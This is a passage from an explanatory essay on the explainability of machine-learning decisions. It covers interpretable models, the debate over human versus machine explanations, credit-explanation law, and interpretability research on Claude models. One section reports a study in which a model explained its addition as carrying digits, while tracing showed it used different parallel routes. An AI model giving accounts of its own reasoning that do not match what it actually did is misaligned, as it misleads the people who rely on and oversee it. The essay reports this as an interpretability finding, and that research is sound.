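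Rudin's alternative is to use models that people can read. On data from one Florida county, a set of three rules predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. She proposes forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well.

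Much depends on how often one does. Rudin's recent work on this uses Rashomon sets, named after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A Rashomon set contains every model, within some chosen class, whose error is within a small margin of the best:

{ f : error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε }.

In an August 2026 AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin argues that these sets tend to be large when the data are noisy. For example, two borrowers with identical records may behave differently, so no model can predict either with certainty, and it is hard to tell a complicated model from a simple one by their results. When many good models exist, some are often simple. Rudin and her collaborators have proved versions of this claim under general conditions.

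A credit-scoring competition asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, on the assumption that readable models would be less accurate. Rudin's team produced scoring systems that fit on a single slide and were as accurate as the black boxes, according to *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report by INFORMS, a professional society for analytics, on her April 2026 keynote there. Her group now computes whole sets of good decision trees, so that a bank or hospital can reject those that contradict what its experts know and choose among the rest.

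Rashomon sets are also a better way to tell which features matter. A feature is important to the prediction if every good model needs it, and replaceable if only some of them use it. Caraker and colleagues' theorem relies on the same fact.

Disagreement between equally accurate models also complicates Rudin's own proposal to use readable models. Two models that are each right about 900 of 1,000 applicants can disagree about as many as 200 of them. A readable model would give a rejected applicant the true reason for its decision, but another model, just as accurate and readable, might have accepted her. The bank would then have to justify its choice of model as well.

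### Where readable models run out

Rudin's original claim was about structured data with meaningful features, such as age, income or number of arrests. The evidence supports her claim for that kind of data, and it is difficult to see why a court should use a secret program with 130 factors when three rules do as well.

Rudin's group has also had some success with images. One widely used network predicted breast cancer years in advance from mammograms, but did not show why a given patient was at risk. The group found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breasts, and built a much simpler model around that asymmetry. *Many Near-Optimal Interpretable Models for High-Stakes Machine Learning Deployment and Discovery*, a Duke University thesis, describes this model as nearly as accurate as the best available. Patients would therefore give up a little accuracy for the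 explanation, which was not the case with the credit scores. The thesis also extends Rashomon sets to image classifiers that users can edit.

Rudin accepts that large language models are a different case. She told AIhub that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable", because nobody has settled what interpretability would mean for them. No short list of meaningful features exists for arbitrary text. The argument from noise is also weaker here, because whether a program runs or a proof is valid is not uncertain in the way a borrower's repayment is. There is therefore less reason to expect a simple model to do as well as a complicated one. Rudin considers black boxes acceptable where mistakes matter little or where a person can check and correct the output. People already use language models for much more than that, so the only alternative to an imperfect explanation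 of these systems is no explanation.

### Whether an approximate explanation is good enough

Many researchers reply to Rudin that an explanation can be useful without being exactly right. The best evidence is still Ribeiro and colleagues' original experiments. In one, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning the classifier's answers on ten photographs, including two mistakes, first without LIME's explanations and then with them.

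| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped, but no group saw the photographs twice without explanations, and nobody saw a false explanation. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the students could have told a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one. Adebayo and colleagues' results suggest that this is difficult to do by eye.

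Another of the experiments avoided this weakness by measuring accuracy rather than people's opinions. A classifier that sorted online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity was right 94% of the time on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy was only 57%. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people with no training in machine learning to use LIME's explanations to find and delete words that seemed irrelevant. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes in all, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages. The web pages provided an independent check, so the result did not depend on every explanation being right.

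Language models can now write post-hoc explanations of other models' outputs, which are easier to read than a list of scores. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) calls this promising but warns that such explanations may contain fabrications and can vary greatly with the wording of the request. An engineer looking for faults can tolerate these problems because she can test each suggestion and discard the bad ones. An applicant rejected by a bank usually receives one explanation and has no access to the network, so an approximate explanation is much less useful to her unless the bank has tested it on her application.

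## 2016 to 2025: Whether machines are held to a higher standard than people

Some defenders of neural networks argue that critics ask machines for something they have never asked of people, since a rejected applicant usually cannot test a loan officer's explanation either. Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, made this point at a talk in Sydney in 2017. According to Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'*, he said that people make a decision first and generate an explanation when someone asks, and that the explanation may not be the true one. He suggested that machine learning might have the same problem if engineers trained one system to give an answer and another to explain it.

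Norvig did not think such explanations would be enough. If a lender refused him a loan and said he lacked collateral, that might be the real reason, or the lender might have disliked his skin colour. He would not be able to tell which from the explanation, whether a person or a machine gave it. He recommended looking at a lender's decisions over many different cases, which can reveal a bias that no single decision shows.

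The statistician Roger Peng was unconvinced, though he accepted that people's explanations may not match how they decide. In *The Machines Learn But We Don't*, Peng (2017) asks why we shouldn't replace a network with a second, more readable model if that model can predict what the network will do. Rudin made much the same argument a year later. Norvig could reply that an explainer that sees the answer first doesn't have to be able to predict it. That is true, but a system that can produce a justification for any answer it receives is a poor guide to why the network gave a particular one.

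Peng also objected that society has ways to hold people accountable for their decisions but has not agreed on who answers for a machine's, which might be the company that sells it, the developers or the data scientists. He compared AI to a tax-dodging multinational, which has many homes and yet none. This is a serious problem, but legislators could solve it by deciding who is liable, without making any network easier to understand.

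Researchers have built an explainer of roughly the kind Norvig described. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) discusses a system by Ehsan and colleagues, who collected people's explanations of their own moves in the video game Frogger and trained a model to attach similar explanations to a network's moves. People preferred these explanations to a robot that only announced its moves. They least liked a robot that reported its confidence values, although those values were probably the closest to what had caused the moves. Designers who train an explainer to satisfy its listeners should therefore expect its explanations to be plausible rather than faithful to the causes of the network's moves.

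### The case against a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, developed the comparison with people into a full argument. They support a legal right to an explanation, but object to what some regulators want the explanation to contain. One of their targets is a 2018 report by a committee of the British House of Lords. It called for delaying the use of deep networks in decisions with a substantial effect on someone's life until they could give a "full and satisfactory explanation". The argument of Zerilli and colleagues runs roughly as follows:

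1. How much transparency a decision requires should depend on what is at stake, not on who or what makes it.
2. People meet the requirement by giving practical reasons, which are a few considerations stated in terms of what they believe and want.
3. People could not give much more, because the mental processes behind their decisions are largely hidden from them.
4. Machines can give explanations of a similar kind.
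5. So practical reasons should be enough from machines too, unless some other difference justifies asking for more.

The second premise draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to explain what something does: by its physics, by its design, or by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. Suppose Mary stays at home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. A list of her brain states would not help her friends understand her decision any better. Zerilli and colleagues are surely right that the inner workings of a network would be similarly unhelpful to most people.

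For the third premise, Zerilli and colleagues cite evidence that human credit checkers rely heavily on the first few seconds and on how much they like an applicant, and that prejudicial publicity affects judges much as it affects jurors. In later experiments by Morris and colleagues, people reported fairly accurately how heavily they had weighed each attribute, which weakens this premise. Zerilli and colleagues suggest that an applicant may most want to know how the factors were weighed. If people can often report this accurately, holding machines to the same standard would mean requiring accurate reports from them too.

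The fourth premise relies on four styles of explanation, illustrated by a driver who does not qualify for the cheapest car insurance. The company could tell her how much each factor counted, how many drivers like her qualified, what happened to a similar customer, or what would have changed the result. For example, it could tell her that she might have qualified if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night, which it can check by running the model again. She would learn almost nothing about her own case from being told that 29% of female drivers qualified. Zerilli and colleagues favour factor weights and statements about what would have changed the result, but their standard mainly concerns the form of an explanation, and a false explanation can have the right form.

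They also consider three differences that might justify asking more of machines. A single program can make decisions about millions of people, but so can a supreme court, and they would hold both to a high standard because the stakes are high. Nobody can punish a program, but it also has no bad motives that punishment would restrain. People on committees have to justify their views to one another, but even an empty justification can persuade a group. In a 1978 experiment, people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue if they heard a reason, even if the reason was only that the person had to make copies.

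The reply about scale is incomplete because a thousand loan officers make different mistakes. An applicant who meets a prejudiced officer at one bank can try another, but if the banks all buy the same model, it may refuse her everywhere for the same bad reason.

Zerilli and colleagues allow one exception. They think a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since there would otherwise be little reason beyond efficiency to use them.

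### Two arguments for asking more of machines

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, start from a principle that Zerilli and colleagues accept, that important decisions should be as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost. Their first argument has four steps:

1. Some outputs can only be properly explained by a system's design.
2. People can more often obtain such an explanation for an algorithm than for a human brain.
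3. People choose the design of algorithms, so they are more responsible for what algorithms do than for what other people do.
4. Algorithms should therefore meet a higher standard by default.

Their example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed in 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor misreported the plane's angle, and an automatic stability system pushed the nose down. Investigators needed to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor. An explanation in terms of beliefs and decisions, such as that the system "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it, would leave this out.

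Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that human behaviour sometimes also needs this kind of explanation. If a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily, looking for her reasons would be misleading. However, scientists often cannot trace a person's behaviour to the wiring of her brain, and they cannot easily change that wiring.

The argument works well for the 737 Max, because engineers wrote its stability system as conventional software. It is less convincing for neural networks, because a bank can have every weight in its network and still not have an explanation for its outputs. The point about responsibility still holds, since a bank can test, alter or replace its network and so has little excuse for leaving a known fault in place.

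Their second argument concerns "proper" black boxes, whose reasons nobody has any way to put into words. They imagine a network that takes in 1,200 pixel values and decides whether a photograph contains a dog. One of its decisive internal features might be

x₁⁷ · (1 / x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅.

Nobody knows what belief about dogs, if any, this formula corresponds to. A saliency map might suggest an approximate reason, but nobody could check that reason against a feature they did not understand. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that such networks can be explained only at the level of design, and that a double standard is therefore unavoidable until better methods exist.

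An explanation at that level would consist of formulas like this one, which would not help a rejected applicant. If a bank's network worked this way, the argument would better support keeping it out of loan decisions than demanding explanations of its outputs. Researchers do not yet know how many features of real networks are this hard to describe, but they can investigate by looking inside the networks.

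Philosophers disagree about what makes neural networks opaque. Raleigh and Knoks take up the question in *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks* (2025), as does Søgaard in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*. Søgaard considers five common properties of deep networks and two kinds of opacity, and argues that each kind comes from only one of the properties. If so, anyone who says that people are black boxes too should check whether brains have the relevant property. Showing that brains and networks are both complicated would not be enough.

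### Comparing networks with real people

Buckner thinks that critics judge neural networks against an exaggerated view of human performance, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". In the debate about black boxes, he says, this bias leads people to confuse what caused a decision with what would show it to be correct. Someone who believes that introspection reveals the causes of her decisions will expect one explanation to cover both, and will fault a network that cannot provide it.

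Buckner discusses images that engineers generate to find out what a single unit in a vision network responds to. Some show strange hybrids, such as "pig-snails" and "camel-birds", which make the network look alien, but researchers who used a similar method on a neuron in a live monkey's brain also got strange hybrids. Buckner also describes patients whose brain hemispheres have been disconnected. Experimenters can show an instruction to walk to only the right hemisphere of such a patient. The left hemisphere, which handles most speech, never receives the instruction, so when they ask the patient why he got up, he may say that he wanted a Coke.

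Buckner concludes from evidence like this and the choice blindness experiments that networks have no fundamental interpretability problem that human minds do not share. That goes further than the evidence, which shows that people can give fluent but wrong accounts of their reasons, but not how often they do. Buckner allows that there may be good reasons to demand more of networks than of people. His conclusion is about how to compare the two fairly, and a bank cannot use it as permission to deploy a network.

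### Reasons that change later behaviour

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, points out a gap in what he calls the "equal opacity argument". Even if people are frequently wrong about their reasons, their decisions may still sometimes be more transparent than a machine's. His own argument does not require people to be good at introspection, because it depends on what they do after they have given a reason:

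1. When someone states a reason, she commits herself to thinking and acting accordingly, and other people may criticise her if she doesn't.
2. She therefore tends to bring her later behaviour into line with the reason.
3. Even if the reason had nothing to do with her original decision, it can then influence later ones, and others can use it to predict them.
4. A program that explains a network's outputs after the fact does not influence the network in this way.
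5. People's explanations can therefore sometimes make their future decisions more transparent than a network's.

Peters worries that people will trust automated explanations of a network's predictions too much, because they are used to dealing with people who try to live up to the reasons they give. If a recruiter says she rejected a candidate for lack of experience and then makes decisions that contradict this, her colleagues will probably accuse her of inconsistency, instead of just revising their theory of how she decides. But if a network predicts reoffending from ethnicity, and a separate program wrongly attributes its predictions to age because age and ethnicity are correlated, the explanation will remain wrong until a programmer discovers and corrects the error.

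The philosopher Richard Moran defended a related idea in his 2001 book *Authority and Estrangement*. If someone asks whether you think it will rain, you normally consider the weather, not the contents of your mind. In Moran's view, you answer by making up your mind, without having to observe it first. Similarly, an officer who says "I'm refusing this because of the debts" may be partly settling what her refusal rests on. An observer might predict her answer perfectly but could not make up her mind for her. On this view, the observer control would miss much of what is special about her position.

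This works better for decisions that are still open than for finished ones. If the officer refused the loan this morning, nothing she decides this afternoon can change what caused her to refuse it, as Peters accepts. His claim about the future is also easier to test than Moran's, because it predicts how people will behave.

Peters cites two kinds of experiment in support. In follow-ups to the choice blindness studies, people who had defended a photograph they had not chosen tended to choose it when shown the same pair again. Strandberg and colleagues gave people false feedback about their own political opinions. Many accepted it, and their changed opinions lasted at least a week, especially if they had given reasons for them.

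These results are good evidence that explaining a choice can strengthen it, but weaker evidence that people start acting on the reason they gave. Someone who praised a woman's dark hair and later chose her again may have become attached to the choice without caring more about hair color. Peters also argues that because others rarely accuse people of inconsistency, people must usually live up to their stated reasons. But most people see too few of anyone else's decisions to notice a pattern, and a rejected applicant typically sees only one.

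Researchers could test the claim more directly with a version of Morris and colleagues' task. Participants would make 100 choices between homes, with half reporting their weights after the first 50 choices and the others only at the end. If Peters is right, those who report halfway should then choose more in line with what they said, even if their reports were wrong about the first 50 choices. The claim would be false if their weights did not change, and it would apply only under supervision if their weights changed only when they expected someone to check.

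The claim that a machine's explanations don't influence its later decisions is true of LIME and SHAP, which leave the network unchanged, but less clearly true of language models. A language model's explanation stays in the text it processes for the rest of a conversation, so it could affect later answers there. The model's weights stay the same, so the effect would not carry over to a new conversation unless engineers also trained the model to match its explanations. Researchers could measure the effect within a conversation by giving a model a series of loan applications and keeping, changing or deleting its earlier explanations.

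Even if Peters is right, a rejected applicant would still not know why the bank refused her, but she might have a better idea of what to do next. If she pays off her debts and returns, an officer who blamed the debts will be under some pressure to approve the loan. A bank could put itself under similar pressure by promising to honour what it says about its network, such as a statement that the applicant would qualify with £1,000 less debt. Peters sets aside such combinations of people and programs and compares one person with one automated system.

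A loan officer's commitment can also be quite vague. She could refuse one applicant whose debt payments take 30% of his income, approve another whose payments take 45%, and still sincerely say that she always considers debt. A stated reason constrains her much less if she does not say how much weight she gives it.

### Whether human error excuses opaque machines

People often misreport their reasons, and others still accept their decisions. This justifies accepting an opaque network's decisions only if people are right to accept the human ones, and for reasons that also apply to the network.

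People are probably not always right to accept human decisions. Norvig's example of the lender who cites collateral but dislikes an applicant's skin colour is a reason to check human lenders. The evidence that publicity affects judges is at least as good a reason to supervise judges as to relax the rules for machines.

People also trust one another for reasons that have little to do with introspection. Peters discusses the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, who argues that legal norms and social checks can make up for the limitations of individual decision-makers. A bank could apply many of these checks to a neural network. Warwick Business School's *How can you trust AI* notes that people trust one another partly because they share a cognitive architecture, which would be harder to reproduce in a network. If a loan officer says that an applicant's debts worried her, another person can guess fairly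 well what else would worry her.

It is much harder to guess how a network will treat an unfamiliar case than how a person will. In an example Buckner cites, a network correctly labelled a picture of a panda with 57.7% confidence. After a change too slight for people to see, it labelled the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Peters adds that experts' intuitions often began as explicit professional rules that they no longer need to think about, whereas a network's tendencies come from data. He admits that experts can absorb prejudices in the same way, and a shared background can lead a listener to hold the same ones.

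Peters (2024) argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that science based on AI does not need full transparency. He imagines a neuroradiologist who supports a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease by pointing to plaques on the scan, describing her training and citing her record of accuracy. Crooked Timber points out that physicists used some Monte Carlo simulations, which rely on repeated random sampling, even though these were inscrutable in practice. Trust without a complete explanation depends on independent checks, as with the black hole images.

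Matched applications are easier to test on a network than on a loan officer, and the results are more precise. Suppose a bank gives its officers 200 applications from one district and 200 that are identical except for the district. The officers refuse 60 of the first group and 40 of the second. The district seems to account for about 20 extra refusals, but the bank cannot tell which ones, because no officer can judge the same application twice as if for the first time. With a network, the bank can change the district on each refused application, run it again, and see which decisions change.

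This test has limits, because other details on the form may still reveal where someone lives, and a bank has to run the test before an applicant can benefit. But it often takes little effort, and a fault in one network can affect every applicant until someone finds it. These are good reasons to test machines more thoroughly than people, even for those who agree with Zerilli and colleagues that nobody should demand an account of a network's inner workings.

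### What the law requires lenders to explain

Zerilli and colleagues treat explaining a decision largely as justifying it. Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have instead required American lenders that refuse credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. A lender cannot just say that she failed to meet its internal standards or reach the required score.

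Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives an applicant must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. If an officer made the decision, the reasons must relate to facts in the applicant's record that the officer reviewed. If a scoring system made it, the lender must disclose the actual reasons even when the applicant does not see how they relate to creditworthiness. The commentary's example is the age of a car. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

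The law therefore requires a lender to give the reasons that actually led to its decision, but not to justify them. This standard applies to people and machines alike. The bank employee who cited an applicant's debts after refusing the loan because of the applicant's district would have broken the rule, even if the debts would have justified a refusal.

For scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. It then reports the factors on which she fell furthest short. An invented example shows that the choice can matter:

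| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 20 | 40 | 28 |
| Time in current job | 28 | 35 | 44 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, the rejected applicant scores 20 points lower on debts and 7 points lower on time in her job, so her debts are the main reason for the rejection. Compared with all applicants, she scores 8 points lower on debts and 16 points lower on time in her job, so her time in the job is the main reason. Shapley values similarly depend on a baseline. These methods also suit systems that add up points, whereas in a neural network the effect of one factor may depend on all the others.

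The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, has special rules for fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Article 15 gives that person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Zerilli and colleagues noted that the regulation mentioned a right to an explanation of the particular decision only in a non-binding recital, and that it was unclear whether such an explanation might include the system's inner workings.

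The EU's Court of Justice clarified the duty to explain automated decisions on 27 February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not. If the agency objected that this would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the interests on each side.

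The ruling requires the agency to explain what caused its assessment, in terms the customer can understand. The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is merely plausible, but the agency does not have to show that its assessment was good. The court's suggestion resembles the counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues proposed and has the same weakness, since a true statement about one factor can leave out another. The right does not cover decisions that an officer makes without automation, so in this respect European law holds machines to a higher standard than people.

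Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that people make with the help of AI. The decision must be based on the output of a listed high-risk system, a category that includes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. It must also have a legal or similarly significant effect that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask whoever used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of its role in the procedure and of the "main elements of the decision", unless other EU law already gives her that right. The Act as adopted in 2024 made the article applicable from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on these systems until December 2027 at the latest, so the date from which applicants can rely on the article depends on what happens to that proposal.

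Explaining the system's role means explaining how it affected the decision, such as whether the officer would have approved the loan without the score. The "main elements" could be either the officer's actual reasons or a justification, and the article does not specify which. If the bank asks the officer how much the score influenced her, its explanation of the system's role will depend on her introspection. The bank could get better evidence by showing officers the same applications with different scores.

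## 2020 to 2026: Explanations read from inside the network

A bank that wants to know how a score influenced its loan officers can only test them from outside or ask them. If the bank runs its own neural network, it can also record every activation as the network processes an application. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagined a network in which examining these activations would reveal only formulas that match no human concept. Researchers have since found many internal states in language models that seem to match human concepts, and have changed some of them to see whether the output changes as expected.

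Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues date modern efforts to 2014, when a study of AlexNet found that early layers detected edges and deeper layers more complex patterns. Others soon found single units in text-processing networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues set out a research programme called "Circuits", which treats a network as a collection of meaningful features connected by algorithms that people can understand.

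Information can be present in a network without influencing its output. Many studies between 2016 and 2019 used probing classifiers, which are small models trained to predict some fact about the input from a layer's activations. If a probe can predict an applicant's district from the activations of the bank's network, the network has encoded the district but may not use it in its decision. To find out, someone has to change the encoded district and see whether the decision changes.

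### Features and circuits

Most single units respond to several unrelated things, so they are usually a poor place to look for concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units, so the concepts have to share units.

Suppose a layer has only two units. The network represents high debt by the activation (1, 0), low income by (0, 1) and a risky district by (0.7, 0.7). Both units respond to a risky district, so neither has a single meaning. The activation (0.7, 0.7) is also ambiguous, since it could mean either a risky district or fairly high debt with fairly low income.

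A sparse autoencoder settles such cases in favor of the description that uses fewer concepts. It is a separate network that learns a long list of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a small number of them. Here it would produce the description based on the district, which takes one feature instead of two. That description is right if the network normally uses only a few concepts at a time. Otherwise, the bank could blame the district for a refusal that came from debt and income.

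This training doesn't require a feature to mean anything to people. Researchers label each feature afterwards by looking at what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common. A label can fit those texts and still be wrong about what the feature does. A circuit is a group of features and the connections through which they produce an output.

### Attribution graphs

In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, published a method for tracing circuits in a working language model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

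A language model of this kind has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one part of the text to another, and layers of ordinary units process the information at each position. The method replaces the ordinary units with features, which gives a second, more readable model called the replacement model. It works as follows:

1. Train a large set of features to reproduce the outputs of the original unit layers while keeping few features active. Claude 3.5 Haiku's replacement has 30 million features.
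2. Run the replacement on one prompt. At each layer, add whatever correction is needed to match the original, and copy the original's attention patterns.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, which is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. A feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.4 contributes 0.8.
4. Remove features and connections with little influence on the output, then label the rest and group similar ones by hand. The result is an attribution graph.
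5. Change the labelled features in the original model, and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The training in the first step minimises

Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × (penalty for active features),

where y is the output of an original layer, ŷ is the replacement's version of it, and λ sets how strongly the training discourages active features.

The replacement is only a rough copy. For a small test model with 18 layers, Ameisen and colleagues found that their largest replacement chose the same next fragment of text as the original on 50% of prompts, after excluding prompts that were easy for the original or that it got wrong. The corrections from the second step make the two models match exactly, but only by adding everything that was missing, and nobody can interpret them. The exact match is therefore no evidence that the two models work in the same way. A feature in the replacement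 can also feed every later layer directly, so the replacement may do in one step what the original does in two. Because the replacement copies the original's attention patterns, the graph cannot explain why the original moved information from one place to another.

An attribution graph is thus a hypothesis about the original model, and the intervention in the last step tests it. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, several groups have since rebuilt the method for models with public weights, so people outside Anthropic can run such tests too.

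### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Nobody could tell from the answer alone whether the model went from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or had memorised the link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in training.

Lindsey and colleagues found signs of both a route through Texas and a shortcut that bypassed it. In their graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that made the model more likely to name a capital. Together with the shortcut, these features raised the probability of "Austin". After settling the labels for these groups of features, the researchers changed the groups in the original model.

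| Change inside the model | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress the "Dallas" features | "Texas" features weaken, "say a capital" features hardly change, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the "capital" features | "Say a capital" features weaken, and "Texas" features hardly change |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | The model continues with something other than a capital |
| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

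The California features came from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. The swap is the most convincing result because the explanation predicted one specific new answer out of thousands of possible words. If the model had relied only on the shortcut, it should have kept answering "Austin". The swap alone shows only that the model can use a state's identity at this point, but with the other results it is good evidence that the model did use Texas.

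To suppress a group of features, the researchers pushed it to a negative multiple of its normal value instead of just turning it off. This puts the model in a condition it would rarely if ever reach by itself. They also had to push harder when they swapped in places that were not American states. Some predictions failed. One graph suggested that features for unfamiliar names make the model decline to answer, but activating them did not make it decline a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of that mechanism. The failure is useful because it shows that the test can show researchers when their hypothesis is wrong.

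The researchers also studied a medical example, which is closer to the kind of decision people want explained. They described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked the model which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances. Its graph included features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not name. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which it had also represented as a possible diagnosis. MYCIN could have given a doctor this sort of explanation in seconds, but here the researchers had to recover it from a system that has no record of rules.

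The researchers had less success with the case of a man who was short of breath and had swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain, a sensible question because it helps distinguish two possible heart conditions. But the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared the two conditions.

### How the model adds, and how it says it adds

The same method showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes and gets the right answer, 95.

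| Route | What the features represent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | About 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | Ends in 5 |

Neither route gives the answer by itself, but together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The model seems to have memorised the table of one-digit sums, as many people do, and to combine it with a rough estimate.

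The last-digit feature was also active in text with no obvious connection to arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The year before the journal was founded ends in 9, so adding 36 gives a year ending in 5, and the model correctly predicted 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that they had labelled the feature correctly.

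The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. Its explanation was that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. They traced the model's answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, so it had not switched to the school method in anticipation of the question.

The model's explanation correctly justifies the answer 95 but doesn't describe how the model arrived at it, so it is plausible without being faithful. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted the weights until the model got sums right, by whatever means worked. The model learned to explain sums from text in its training data, where people generally describe carrying. An observer who knew only that 36 + 59 = 95 would have given the same explanation, and Nisbett and Wilson thought people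 also explain themselves as an observer would.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the cause of one particular answer and compared it with the model's account of that answer. This makes their example cleaner in one respect than the experiments that relied on averages. If they had only asked the model, they would have had no reason to doubt its reply.

The model's explanation is partly right, because the model did combine 6 and 9 to get a final 5. The graph is also incomplete, so it is stronger evidence that the two routes exist than that no carrying took place. Still, the approximate route already supplies the tens digit, so a carried 1 isn't needed. The more serious limit is that the evidence comes from one sum and one small model. It shows that a model's explanation can differ from the cause of its answer, but not how often this happens. Researchers have studied the frequency mainly by testing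 the reasoning that models write before they answer.

### Turning activations into text

According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained person usually needs an hour or two to get a clear overall picture from an attribution graph, and longer to test it. On 7 May 2026 Anthropic introduced a method that produces an explanation in ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in full.

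A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model being studied. The verbaliser receives a single activation in place of a word and writes a few short passages describing it. The reconstructor produces an approximation of the original activation from those passages alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is accurate, and adjusts the reconstructor at the same time. The method doesn't need examples of correct explanations, and none are available.

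The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, and h̄ is the average activation. Ignoring the text and always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report scores of 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models.

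Rewarding reconstruction does not by itself produce readable text. In some early runs, the text became garbled as the score rose. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by another Claude model, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of a passage. This raises the score to about 0.3 or 0.4. During the main training, a penalty also limits how far the verbaliser drifts from its earlier style. The finished reconstructor seems to use the ordinary meaning of the text, since paraphrasing a description or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly.

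The descriptions have led to at least one discovery that the researchers could confirm independently. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model, sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The verbaliser's text referred to the user as a Russian speaker well before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left untranslated, and they later found such examples.

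### Editing an explanation

If a description of an activation is correct, editing the description should provide a useful way to change the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet. Claude Opus 4.6 was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and normally ended the next line with "rabbit". The verbaliser's description mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

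The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the text, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the old and new texts through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at the line break. Once the change was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. When the researchers replaced the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

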